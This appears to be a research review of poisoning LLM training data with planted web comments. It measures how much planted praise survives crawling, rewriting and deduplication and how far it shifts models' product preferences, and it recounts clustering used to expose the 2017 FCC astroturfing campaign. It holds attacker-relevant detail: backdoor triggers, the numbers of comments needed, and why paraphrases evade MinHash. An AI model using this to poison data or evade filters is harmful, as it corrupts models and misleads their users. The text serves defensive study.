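Some crawlers do run the scripts, so the team also loaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% of the units appeared in an iframe, a window within the page whose content the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% put text on the page, but advertisers had written none of it. Two thirds of that text consisted of topic suggestions that Google generates when it has no advertisement to show, and the rest was stray program code.

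The result does not cover sponsored articles, affiliate links or advertisements that publishers add to their own pages. A paid article about the Brenlow on a cookery site is ordinary page text, and a crawler would collect it like any other article.

### Rewriting a corpus

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training. Olmo 3's developers similarly had GPT-4o-mini turn Reddit posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions, and used 5.9 billion tokens of these in a later stage of training.

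Graf and colleagues tested whether rewriting also removes poison. Zhang, Rando and colleagues had designed four kinds of attack, and Graf and colleagues planted each kind in more than 250 documents that had passed all the filters. GPT-4o-mini then paraphrased every document, one paragraph at a time, in the style of Wikipedia.

Crude poison nearly vanished, with gibberish surviving in 1.2% of documents and word-for-word repetition of a prompt in 1.0%. In the attack meant to make a model answer harmful requests, 70% of the harmful content survived but only 6.7% of the triggers, without which the backdoor is useless. Claims that one product or fact beats another survived in 65.3% of documents. This is expected because the rewriting model had instructions to change the words but keep the meaning, and a claim doesn't depend on its exact wording.

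Rewriting also makes planted comments harder to detect. If 10,000 pages carry the same comment, an exact search for short repeated passages can find it, but the search no longer works after a paraphrasing model has varied the wording of each copy. The search therefore needs to come before the rewriting, which would otherwise turn a crude campaign into a paraphrased one.

*Be Kind, Rewrite* (May 2026) proposes a kind of rewriting that is meant to remove the message too. Its prompt tells the model that it is a safety auditor and that an attacker has altered the text, and asks it to take out any malicious intent, including false information, manipulation and propaganda. The paper describes backdoors with triggers such as "BadMagic", and the prompt is for single user queries, not web pages. This approach probably would not work on the kettle campaign. The auditor would need to know that the Brenlow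 does not exist, since nothing else about the praise is malicious. If a model were told to assume an attacker behind every text in a corpus, it could also tone down many honest opinions.

### What the models learned

Because belief claims survived rewriting best, the team used them for its training experiments. It trained models of five sizes on data that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The poisoned text consisted of short exchanges in which a user asks a question and an assistant recommends the favoured company. The team then measured how often each model preferred that company, before and after fine-tuning for chat.

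Clean models chose the favoured side between 51% and 57% of the time. The table shows the rise above that baseline in percentage points, averaged over the three pairs. The first number in each cell is from before chat training and the second is from after it.

| Parameters | 0.001% of tokens poisoned | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 / 1.8 | 9.5 / 5.5 | 18.6 / 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 / 3.1 | 16.0 / 5.3 | 20.1 / 5.6 |
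| 260 million | 6.5 / 4.2 | 15.1 / 2.9 | 19.6 / 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 / 1.5 | 17.6 / 2.7 | 20.7 / 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 / 2.3 | 18.7 / 3.3 | 19.0 / 2.6 |

Before chat training, larger models were more sensitive to small doses. At 0.001%, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. Raising the dose a hundredfold, to 0.1%, less than doubled the effect in the largest model.

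Chat training removed most of the shift, and more of it in the larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. In those two, the remaining shift no longer rose steadily with the dose. The 709-million-parameter model had a shift of 1.5 points at the lowest dose and 0.9 at the highest, which suggests that differences of a point or two are mostly noise. The 2.3 points left in the largest model at 0.001% may therefore be partly noise too.

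The wording of the poison also mattered. Graf and colleagues concede that comments labelled "User" and "Assistant" would be easy to filter out, so they repeated the experiment at the 0.1% dose with the same kind of exchange but no labels. The largest model shifted by 18.2 points before chat training, almost as much as with labels. After chat training the shift was −0.3 points, effectively zero.

Large models may not be safe from planted opinions, since the belief manipulation by Zhang, Rando and colleagues persisted through chat training in larger models. But their poison was also in chat form, so the two studies leave open how much a comment in plain prose can influence a finished chatbot.

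### How large the dose was

The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on 52 billion tokens. At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, about 520,000 of those tokens were poison, or roughly 10,000 comments of about 50 tokens each. That is slightly more text than the 250-document backdoor used, split into far smaller pieces.

Those 10,000 comments came from no more than 40 different texts, so each text appeared at least 250 times. The experiment tested how heavy repetition of a few dozen reworded recommendations affects a model. It did not test a fully paraphrased campaign, in which all 10,000 comments would differ. Such a campaign might do better if the advantage of paraphrases in the *Hubble* biographies carries over to opinions.

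At the HalfLife rates, about 4% of comments planted on pages that accept them would reach training (0.719 × 0.055). Someone would have to post about 250,000 comments to deliver this dose of 10,000.

Whether that would be enough for a modern model depends on whether the number of poisoned documents matters or their share of the corpus, which the 250-document studies left open. Olmo 3 trained on 5.9 trillion tokens in its main stage. If the share matters, 0.001% of those tokens is 59 million, or about 1.2 million surviving comments, and a campaign would have to post some 30 million comments for that many to survive. The December 2025 crawl contained perhaps 73 million pages that accept comments from outsiders, so the campaign would need to reach two in five of them, and it is hard to see how spam filters would miss that. If only the number matters, an ordinary spammer could easily post the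 quarter of a million comments required.

Graf and colleagues expect languages with less text online to be more exposed, because a campaign needs fewer documents to make up a large share of what is available. They also note that developers who publish their data and filters, as the makers of Olmo 3 do, make it easier for attackers to prepare. The team needed that same openness to measure the survival of planted comments.

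### Changes to the pipeline and to websites

The team did not test any of the defences it proposes, but other sources show what some of them would involve.

One proposal is to flag pages where anyone can post without logging in, and to give them less weight. This would affect about 3.4% of pages, far fewer than the 40% that Dolma 3 discards for their length. The drawback is that small blogs and local sites would also get less weight, since they often have open comment forms and honest content. A crawler would also have to record the flag before extracting the page's plain text, because extraction removes the form. The flag would still miss the kettle firm's own sites, where the praise is in the article.

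Another approach is to compare snapshots of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as a higher risk. Many pages have no earlier snapshot, since 783 million of the 2.16 billion pages (36%) in the December 2025 release were at addresses that Common Crawl had never visited. For the rest, a simple check for changes would raise too many alarms. Common Crawl estimates that the overlap in exact content between monthly crawls is around 1%, which is about the estimate's margin of error. The overlap is low partly because the crawler visits different pages each month, but also because the dates, menus and lists of related articles on a page change all the time. The comparison would therefore have to isolate the comments, and it would have to run before deduplication, which may discard the older snapshot. Even then, most new comments are from ordinary readers, so the date is useful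 mainly in combination with another signal, such as the same product appearing under hundreds of old articles in one week.

Website owners could prevent some planted comments by requiring an account, limiting how fast one visitor can post, or using moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. WordPress was present on 85.2% of the pages with comment software and on 79% of those open to anyone, so a change in its default settings would reach most of them. However, corpus builders don't control these measures, which also wouldn't remove comments already in the archives.

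The most practical proposal is to separate comments from the main text during extraction, which existing software already partly supports. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text*, the extractor behind Dolma 3, can strip menus, sidebars, footers and some advertisements, and a Resiliparse setting controls whether comment sections count as main content. Trafilatura's *Core functions* lists a similar setting for the extractor used in FineWeb, which includes comments by default. Both tools recognise page elements by simple rules, so they would miss some comment sections on unusual sites.

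Dropping every comment would also throw away useful text. On a forum, the answers to a question are the content, and the developers of Olmo 3 deliberately included Reddit discussions. A corpus builder could instead store each comment as a separate document, with the address and date of its page, and run deduplication on the comments alone. The 40 texts in the experiment by Graf and colleagues would then stand out, because each has hundreds of identical copies on unrelated sites. Deduplication would still miss comments that all differ in wording, and the corpus builder would have to compare comments by meaning to find those.

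## Searching Olmo 3's training data by meaning

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched about 260GB of Olmo 3's training data for passages that matched questions from standard tests in content but not in wording. They wanted to know whether the model had in effect seen the questions before it was tested, and they checked how many of the matches were real. A defender looking for a paraphrased poisoning campaign faces a similar matching problem.

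Most corpus builders still compare only wording. The arithmetic of that method shows how little chance it has against a paraphrase.

### The arithmetic of MinHash

The overlap between two documents' n-grams has a standard name, Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the two documents' sets of distinct n-grams, so J is the number of n-grams in both divided by the number in at least one. For the kettle sentences about descaling and cleaning, J was 13/15.

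MinHash estimates J without comparing the sets. A hash function turns each n-gram into a number that looks random but is always the same for that n-gram. The program applies the function to every n-gram in a document and keeps only the smallest result. The two kettle sentences have 15 distinct n-grams between them, and each is equally likely to get the smallest number. The sentences keep the same number only if the smallest belongs to one of the 13 n-grams they share, so the chance of a match is 13/15, which is J. Repeating this with about a hundred different hash functions gives each document a short list of numbers, and the share of positions where two lists match estimates J.

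Comparing every pair of lists would still take too long. The program therefore cuts each list into b bands of r numbers and treats two documents as duplicates if they agree on a whole band. Sorting the documents by band puts the matching ones side by side, so the program never looks at the other pairs. If two documents have a Jaccard similarity of s, they agree on any one number with probability s and on a whole band with probability sʳ. The chance that they agree on at least one of the b bands is

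P(match) = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) used five-word runs and 112 hash functions, split into 14 bands of 8. For a pair with a similarity of 0.75, the chance of agreeing on a given band is 0.75⁸, about 0.10, and the chance of a match is 1 − 0.90¹⁴, about 77%. The first four figures below come from the paper, and the rest come from the formula.

| Share of five-word runs in common | Chance that FineWeb's settings catch the pair |
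|---|---|
| 85% | 98.8% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 75% | 77% |
| 70% | 56% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 30% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 10% | 1 in 7 million |

Suppose every pair among the 300 kettle pages shared 10% of its five-word runs, which is a lot for thorough rewordings. The expected number of matches among the 44,850 pairs would be about 0.006. FineWeb's method also links matches into chains, so if page A matches B and B matches C, all three form one group. This helps against a less thorough campaign in which some pages keep similar wording, but a chain can't start without a match.

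Using more hash functions doesn't solve the problem. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes 450 bands of 20, or 9,000 hashes per document. Those settings have a sharper cutoff, catching 76% of pairs at a similarity of 0.75 and 99.4% at 0.8, but they are even less likely than FineWeb's to match a pair at 0.1. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) adds a second check, which compares the candidates' full token sequences and rejects pairs that aren't similar enough. This removes false matches but can't recover missed ones. Looser bands would catch pairs at 0.1, but they would also match any two short pages with the same cookie notice. No setting separates paraphrases from unrelated pages, because both share about as many n-grams.

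Corpus builders also have little reason to look for small groups of duplicates. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated 96 crawls against each other, models trained on the result hardly improved. In one old crawl, the 10% of the data that remained was worse than the 90% they had removed. They suspect that the benefit comes from deleting groups of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that deleting groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm. They therefore deduplicated each crawl separately. The 26 kettle pages that might get through FineWeb's filters would be one of the small groups they prefer not to delete.

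### Deduplication by meaning

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, replaced the n-grams with embeddings. Their method has four steps:

1. An existing model turns each document into an embedding.
2. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k clusters, each around its own centre.
3. Within each cluster, the program computes the cosine similarity of every pair and marks the pairs above a threshold.
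4. From each group of marked documents, the program keeps one and deletes the others.

Clustering saves time. With 50,000 clusters of equal size, comparing two billion pages would take about 11 hours instead of the 63 years calculated earlier, not counting the time to compute the embeddings. But the program misses any pair of pages that k-means has put in different clusters.

Abbas and colleagues tested the method mainly on LAION, a collection of captioned images. After they deleted half of 440 million images, a model trained on the rest lost only 0.47 percentage points of accuracy on a standard recognition test. For text, they used parts of C4, the web corpus described in the first section. Small language models trained for longer on the reduced text used 10% to 15% less computation to match models trained on the full text.

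At strict thresholds, the method caught templated pages in C4 in which only a name or a place changed. At looser thresholds, it caught a cluster made up mostly of advertisements for Nike shoes, which often shared no template or exact wording. A paraphrased campaign for a kettle would probably look much like that cluster. The paper counts the shoe advertisements as redundant. Whether one advertiser or fifty wrote them does not matter for saving computation, but a defender would need to know.

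For these experiments, the team decided how much data to keep, then tried thresholds on a tenth of the clusters and adjusted them until the size was right. A defender who copied the threshold would be using a value chosen for dataset size, not one that marks where two texts begin to mean the same thing.

NVIDIA now documents the same procedure as a standard tool for preparing training data, so a corpus builder no longer has to write the software. *Olmo 3*'s developers did not use a step of this kind. *Olmo 3* reports that deduplicating by wording also removed a weak sign of a document's quality, the number of copies it had. That number would be useful to a defender too. Deduplication normally keeps no record of the groups it deletes, but a log of each group's size, sites and dates would be easy to keep and would show where someone had repeated the same message.

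### How many close matches are wrong

Far larger corpora have since gone through semantic deduplication. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an English corpus built at the Chinese company Meituan from twelve years of Common Crawl. MinHash cut 23.29 billion documents to 7.97 billion, and semantic deduplication then removed another 19.4% of those, leaving 6.42 billion.

Much of what MinHash had missed was benign. The team found tax calculators for many jurisdictions, salary calculators for each state and reference sheets for colour codes. A single cluster could hold hundreds of thousands of such pages, and in the worst cluster 99.96% were duplicates. Other matches were old and new snapshots of the same page, which had changed just enough for their similarity to fall below the MinHash threshold.

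Li and colleagues then had GPT-4o label pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.90 and 1.00. They report the results as false positive rates, which appear to be the share of matches in each similarity band that were not real duplicates. This differs from the false-alarm rate, which is the share of all innocent items that a detector flags.

| Cosine similarity | Wrong matches, judging by one pair | Wrong matches, after voting |
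|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1.00 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.96 to 0.98 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.95 to 0.96 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94 to 0.95 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.92 to 0.94 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.90 to 0.92 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

Even among pairs with nearly identical embeddings, more than a third were wrong. The team attributes some of these errors to specialised writing, in which honest documents share so many technical terms that their embeddings are close together. One of the four embedding models tested was wrong more than 40% of the time at high similarities. The same threshold also meant very different degrees of similarity in different models, so a figure such as 0.95 can't be interpreted without knowing which model produced it.

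The last column shows the effect of a voting rule. Each close match adds penalty points to a document, from 2 for a similarity just above 0.90 to 8 for one above 0.99. The program deletes the document only if its total exceeds 10, so a single match is never enough, but two matches above 0.99 or six between 0.90 and 0.92 are.

This rule happens to be suited to catching a campaign, because a page with one chance lookalike stays, while each of 26 surviving kettle pages could collect points from the 25 others. But pages on a popular subject also have many possible partners, and at best more than a fifth of the matches were still wrong after voting. No one has published how close 300 pages about one product, written as blog posts, recipes and forum answers, would be to each other in this embedding space. If most pairs fell below 0.90, the rule would not count them.

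### Crowding in a large corpus

Innocent matches also become more common as a corpus grows. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, embedded about 190 million pages from a deduplicated, educational part of FineWeb, using the embedding model that Li and colleagues had picked as the best of their four. They drew random subsets of 10,000 to 100 million pages and measured how close each page was to its nearest neighbour. If the embeddings were spread evenly, the average gap would follow a power law:

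gap ∝ N^(−2/d)

The gap is 1 minus the cosine similarity to the nearest neighbour, N is the number of documents, and d is the number of dimensions. In subsets of up to about a million pages, the gap shrank at a steady rate of this kind. Beyond ten million pages, it shrank much faster. A threshold that produces few false matches on a small random sample can therefore produce far more per page on the full corpus.

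Machine-written text becomes crowded at a smaller corpus size. In a corpus of 44 million synthetic documents, the break came at about a tenth of the size. Since honest publishers increasingly write with language models, their pages may become more alike each year, which would make a campaign written by the same models harder to detect.

The study also compared the directions in which different documents push a model's weights during training. In small models, the directions for a text and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English texts. In more capable models, they were clearly similar. An attacker's many rewordings of a text may therefore affect a large model much as many copies would. However, Kazdan and colleagues tested translations and garbled spelling, not ordinary paraphrases.

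### Rephrased exam questions

Searching for reworded test questions is an older idea than the Olmo 3 search. In 2023, developers mostly tried to keep benchmarks (standard tests for language models) out of their training data by searching for shared strings. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed that this method could miss reworded questions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, a Meta model, on reworded questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam mentioned earlier. Its MMLU score rose from 54.8 to 85.9, and a search for shared runs of ten words found nothing.

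The team then compared detectors on 200 pairs of questions for each of three MMLU subjects. Half of the pairs were a question and its rewording, and half were random. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pairs that are real) and recall (the share of real pairs that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is 1 for a perfect detector, and flipping a coin would score 0.5 here.

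| Detector | Abstract algebra | Sociology | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-word overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, English model | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 |
| Embeddings, then GPT-4 as judge | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

The zeros are weaker evidence against string search than they appear, because the team's procedure rejected rewordings that a string search could still match. The collapse of one embedding model on US history is more informative. Yang and colleagues found that no single threshold suited every subject. At a threshold of 0.8, embedding search worked for algebra but missed rewordings in sociology. At 0.4, it flagged many unrelated algebra questions, because algebra questions all resemble each other. A web corpus covers far more subjects than MMLU's 57, so a single threshold would be too strict for some and too loose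 for others.

The most consistent detector used an embedding search to pick out the nearest candidates, then used GPT-4 to classify each pair as the same question or not. It scored 0.974 to 0.995 on rewordings of HumanEval, a programming test, even when the rewording was in another programming language. It also found real leaks, including rewordings of 31 of HumanEval's 164 problems in a 4GB sample of The Stack, a collection of code for training.

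### The search of Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues used the same two stages on much more text. They split a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of the data from three later training stages into pieces of 50 to 2,048 tokens, then embedded each piece. The embedding model had 8 billion parameters and ranked second on a public leaderboard at the time. Eight Nvidia H100 GPUs took about two days to process the 260GB.

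Splitting documents into pieces could make the planted comments from the previous section easier to find. One embedding for a whole recipe page would mostly reflect the recipe, but a comment in a short piece of its own could still match other comments. The planted comments were about 50 tokens long, just enough to meet the team's minimum.

The researchers compared every piece with questions from four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (programming competition problems), MuSR (murder mysteries) and ZebraLogic (grid puzzles). For the two programming benchmarks, they took the 0.1% of pieces closest to each question, selected up to 100 from each dataset and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each was a real duplicate of the question. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then checked the pairs that Flash had flagged.

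Every MBPP exercise had at least one duplicate in the data, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. For MuSR, the highest cosine similarity was only about 0.4, and the researchers found no duplicates when they read the top matches themselves. For ZebraLogic, they found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test in one of the later training sets. The Olmo developers have since corrected that mistake.

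The team used labels for 128,408 pairs to plot the share of real duplicates against cosine similarity. The share was under 1% below a similarity of about 0.35, rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and was between 60% and 85% above 0.8, with wide margins of error because few pairs were that close. This looks better than the *CuraWeb* figures, where a similarity of 0.91 was usually a false match, but the embedding models and definitions of a duplicate differ. The curve also covers only pieces that were already among the closest 0.1% to a known question.

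### What standard filters removed

Spiesberger and colleagues next ran the confirmed pairs through developers' published decontamination methods, which are filters meant to keep test questions out of training data. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs.

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared run of 13 words (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
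| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at 80% similarity plus a 13-word check | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods together, including two for code | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Of nine model releases whose procedures the team reviewed, only Gemini 2.5's mentioned a check by meaning, and it gave no details.

These percentages are not catch rates for paraphrases, because the team counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. Only 9.9% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs and 19.3% of the confirmed MBPP pairs were rewordings in the same language. The largest group, with 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs, consisted of different problems that the same algorithm solves, which no one would expect a string search to match.

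Still, the MBPP figures allow a rough estimate for rewordings alone. If every pair removed had been a rewording, the methods would have caught 0.57 of 19.3 percentage points, or about 3%, and the real figure is probably lower. The estimate is rough because the team sorted only a sample of the MBPP pairs, with at most five per exercise. In a separate check on duplicates the team had generated itself, cosine similarity usually distinguished the duplicates from other pairs better than measures of shared wording did.

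### How reliable the judge was

The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to test Gemini 3 Flash as a judge of duplicates. It identified at least 96% of the pairs that they considered the same task, whether reworded or nearly verbatim. When the test question was only a special case of the training example, it missed 30.4% of pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly classified at most 5.5% of the non-duplicate pairs as duplicates. Each category had only around 20 pairs, so all of these rates are uncertain by several percentage points or more.

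The effect of a 5.5% error rate depends on how many of the candidate pairs are real duplicates. If 70% of 10,000 pairs were real, as might be the case above a similarity of 0.8, the judge would accept about 6,720 real pairs and at most 165 false ones, so nearly 98% of the pairs it accepted would be real. If only 1% were real, it would accept 96 real pairs and up to 545 false ones, and only 15% of the accepted pairs would be real. The judge is therefore useful only after the embedding search has removed most of the unrelated material, and a second reading by a stronger model is worth the money.

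Small open models can also do the judging. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two on Gemini's verdicts, one for CodeForces and one for MBPP. On new pairs, about 97% of those the models flagged were duplicates by Gemini's standard, and the models found 84% of the CodeForces duplicates and 89% of the MBPP ones. A quarter of the new pairs were duplicates, so precision would drop on a mixture closer to a real corpus, where duplicates are rarer. The small models also learned Gemini's mistakes.

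### Same subject, different content

The team also tested whether close matches that are not duplicates affect a model. It fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of the MuSR mysteries, and accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both that half and the half without duplicates. Fine-tuning on the corpus passages with the most similar embeddings, none of which were duplicates, left accuracy between 65% and 69%. Such passages made almost no difference on MBPP and made the model worse on ZebraLogic.

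This is an argument against deleting everything close in meaning to a suspicious page. The model did not learn from text on the same subject what it learned from the duplicates, so removing that text would discard useful data for no benefit. But fine-tuning on puzzles differs from pretraining on opinions, and a page that praises rival kettles may well influence a model in ways that a lookalike puzzle does not.

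Small numbers of reworded mysteries also raised accuracy. In a more realistic test, the researchers mixed 500 rewordings, four for each of 125 original mysteries, into 10,000 examples. All three models tested ended up 10 to 11 points more accurate on mysteries without duplicates than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, exact copies didn't give this benefit, which fits the finding from *Hubble* that models learn more from varied wording than from repetition. But the difference between copies and rewordings could have been chance (p = 0.084), and both worked about equally well in the other two models.

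### From known questions to an unknown campaign

Spiesberger and colleagues knew what they were looking for, so they only had to compare roughly 2,000 test questions with about 350 million pieces of text, which makes 7 × 10¹¹ comparisons. A defender who doesn't know the message has to compare the pieces with each other, which makes 6 × 10¹⁶ pairs, almost 90,000 times as many. Clustering reduces that number enough that computation is not the main obstacle.

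Deciding what to ask the judge is harder. Two programming exercises usually either set the same task or don't, and the researchers could check this by hand. With kettle pages, even a perfectly accurate judge would also flag honest reviews that make the same claims. It could remove the complaints that an embedding search mistakes for praise, but no instructions would enable it to tell whether one firm wrote two matching pages.

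Sampling is also unlikely to find a small campaign. A 1% sample of a corpus is enough to show that exercises as common as MBPP's have duplicates, because those duplicates are so numerous. But if 26 kettle pages reached the corpus, a 1% sample would have a 77% chance of containing none of them and about a 3% chance of containing the two or more needed for a match. A search for a small campaign therefore has to cover the whole corpus, which takes roughly a hundred times as much compute as embedding the sample.

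The method carries over best when a defender already suspects a specific claim. Someone at an AI company who has heard of the Brenlow can write down the claim, embed it and compare it with everything in the corpus. If the full corpus held 35 billion pieces, the comparison would take 35 seconds at a billion pieces a second, once the corpus had been embedded. The judge can then check whether a passage asserts that the Brenlow boils fast and never furs up. The error rates measured on programming exercises may not hold for such claims, and Yang and colleagues' trouble with US history suggests testing each subject separately.

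A defender with no specific suspicion has no obvious order in which to read the clusters. If they were ranked by size, tax tables and salary calculators would come first, and a cluster of 26 kettle pages would be very far down the list.

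## The 2017 net neutrality comments: a reworded campaign found by clustering

Reading clusters in order of size can reveal a campaign if it is large enough. In November 2017, Jeff Kao reported on HackerNoon that, without knowing the message in advance, he had found 1.3 million reworded versions of it among more than 22 million public comments to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

US agencies must invite comments on a proposed rule and consider the relevant ones. In 2017, the FCC proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging more for faster access to them. All 1.3 million comments in the campaign supported the repeal, which the FCC approved that December.

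### From 22 million comments to one template

Kao first looked for exact duplicates with MD5, a hash function that turns a text into a short string of characters. Identical texts always give the same string, and changing one letter gives a different one. He did not clean the comments beforehand, because stray characters might be clues to how someone had submitted them. He found 2,955,182 distinct texts.

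Many of the remaining texts still differed by only a few characters or a signature, so Kao grouped them by meaning. He used a simpler kind of embedding than the ones in the Olmo 3 search. Each word has a fixed vector, which lies close to the vectors of words that people use in similar contexts, and the vector for a comment is the average over its words:

v = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

Here wᵢ is the vector of the i-th word and n is the number of words. Swapping "rules" for "regulations" replaces one vector in the sum with a similar one, so the average hardly changes. Word order has no effect, so "The FCC should repeal the rules, not keep them" and "The FCC should keep the rules, not repeal them" have the same average, although they have opposite meanings.

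Kao then clustered the comments in two passes. In the first, he looked for tight groups using DBSCAN, which links texts within a set distance of each other, and a hierarchical method, which starts with every text as its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. Kao later added a correction saying that the hierarchical method was the one that picked out the 1.3 million comments. He removed the obvious groups, which left about 2 million texts.

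For looser groups, he ran HDBSCAN on a sample of 100,000 of these. This algorithm looks for places where texts lie more densely than in their surroundings, so it doesn't need one distance threshold for the whole collection, and it leaves out texts that fit nowhere. Kao then assigned each of the other texts to one of the clusters or marked it as an outlier. Because HDBSCAN did not work well with cosine similarity, he scaled every vector to length 1 and used ordinary distance, which ranks pairs in the same order:

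distance² = 2 − 2 × cos(u, v)

A cosine similarity of 0.98, for example, corresponds to a distance of 0.2.

The two passes produced nearly 150 clusters, each containing a few dozen to a few million comments. The 20 largest campaigns accounted for more than 17 million comments. Fewer than 800,000 comments were neither duplicates nor members of a cluster.

Unlike the other clusters, which were full of repeated language, the largest cluster in favour of repeal consisted almost entirely of unique comments with the same tone and argument. Kao lined these comments up with regular expressions, search patterns that can allow several alternatives at each position, and found a template in which software had filled each slot with one of several synonyms.

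### Why a template defeats string matching and still gives itself away

A short template of this kind might be:

I [urge / ask / call on] the FCC to [repeal / undo / reverse] the [rules / regulations / restrictions].

A template sentence with three slots and three options for each slot can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 different sentences. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (Weiss, 2019) counts 3⁸ = 6,561 variants of one sentence from the real template, using eight slots with three options each. Two such sentences together would give 43 million combinations, nearly twice the number of comments the FCC received.

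"I urge the FCC to repeal the rules" and "I ask the FCC to undo the regulations" share one of 11 distinct three-word runs, an overlap of 9%. Researchers who study public comments still use this overlap to find form letters. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) analyzed 6,513 comments to the US Environmental Protection Agency and grouped those with at least 70% of their three-word runs in common. About a third of the comments fell into such groups. Comments generated from a template with many slots could fall below that threshold.

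But the template has a small, fixed vocabulary, so one regular expression listing its nine options matches all 27 sentences. Someone writing independently might match a single short sentence by chance, but is very unlikely to match a whole paragraph with dozens of slots. A match on a long template is therefore strong evidence of a common source, unlike closeness in an embedding space.

The campaign also made up a large share of the collection. No template comment appeared more than twice, so at least 650,000 of them were different, accounting for between 22% and 44% of all the distinct texts. Kao's second pass would probably have missed a campaign of 26 comments, because it formed clusters from a 5% sample.

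Kao called the unclustered comments "organic". He read a random sample of 1,000 and found only three that clearly supported repeal, so he estimated that more than 99% of the organic comments favoured keeping the rules. The sample is good evidence of what those comments said, but weaker evidence that 800,000 separate people wrote them, since a small or thoroughly reworded campaign would also have been left unclustered.

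### What company records added

The New York Attorney General's office could demand records from the companies involved. Its May 2021 report concluded that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, according to the Associated Press (Arbel, 2021).

Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reported that Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments. The coalition hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details and sell them to marketers. These companies were meant to recruit commenters with prizes such as gift cards, but they invented the responses and attached real people's names without asking them. On the other side, one college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million fake comments in favour of the rules,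 according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

One advertising firm, which BuzzFeed News identified as LCX Digital, said it had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to take part. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* reports that investigators found the firm had copied about 1.4 million of the names from records stolen in a data breach. In 2023, LCX and its principals agreed to pay $500,000 to New York and the San Diego District Attorney (Insurance Journal, 2023). The number of names is close to the size of Kao's template campaign, but that alone doesn't show that the two sets of comments were the same.

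Kao had counted about 8.6 million comments in favour of repeal, and reasoned that if even a quarter of them were spam, more than 2 million were fake. The Attorney General's figure of 8.5 million suggests that nearly all of them were. Kao could not have determined from the wording which estimate was right, because an honest drive, in which supporters sign a letter written by a campaign group, also produces huge numbers of identical texts. The industry's comments were fake because the people named on them had not agreed to send them.

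An astroturfing campaign imitates a grassroots movement. *When Detection Fails* (2025) points out that the opinion in such a campaign may be sincere or true, and that the deception is about how many people hold it. Checking the claims in the comments would therefore not have exposed the 2017 campaign.

Later accounts sometimes overstate what the clusters showed. Weiss attributes more than 21 million comments to search-and-replace software, but Kao had shown this only for the 1.3 million and wrote that each of the other clusters would need its own investigation. It was also impossible to tell from the text who had paid for the campaign. Using company records, the Attorney General found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs, but found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud.

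An agency can also ask the people named on the comments whether they sent them. In 2025, an air-quality regulator in southern California received more than 20,000 comments against a plan to phase out gas appliances, all sent through a platform called CiviClick. According to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, the agency's staff contacted a small sample of the senders and got five replies. Two people confirmed their messages, and three knew nothing about them. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the comments were fake. CiviClick advertises AI tools for writing letters, but it is unclear how this campaign used them. Canary Media reported that environmental and public health advocates later pressed officials to investigate. This check would be difficult for a corpus builder, because many web pages don't name an author.

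### Matching the words that software leaves alone

Spammers were swapping synonyms on web pages well before 2017. They used software to "spin" an existing article into hundreds of versions, then posted these on many sites with links to a page they wanted search engines to rank higher. *DSpin* (Zhang, Wang and Voelker, 2014) detects spun articles using the words that the software does not change.

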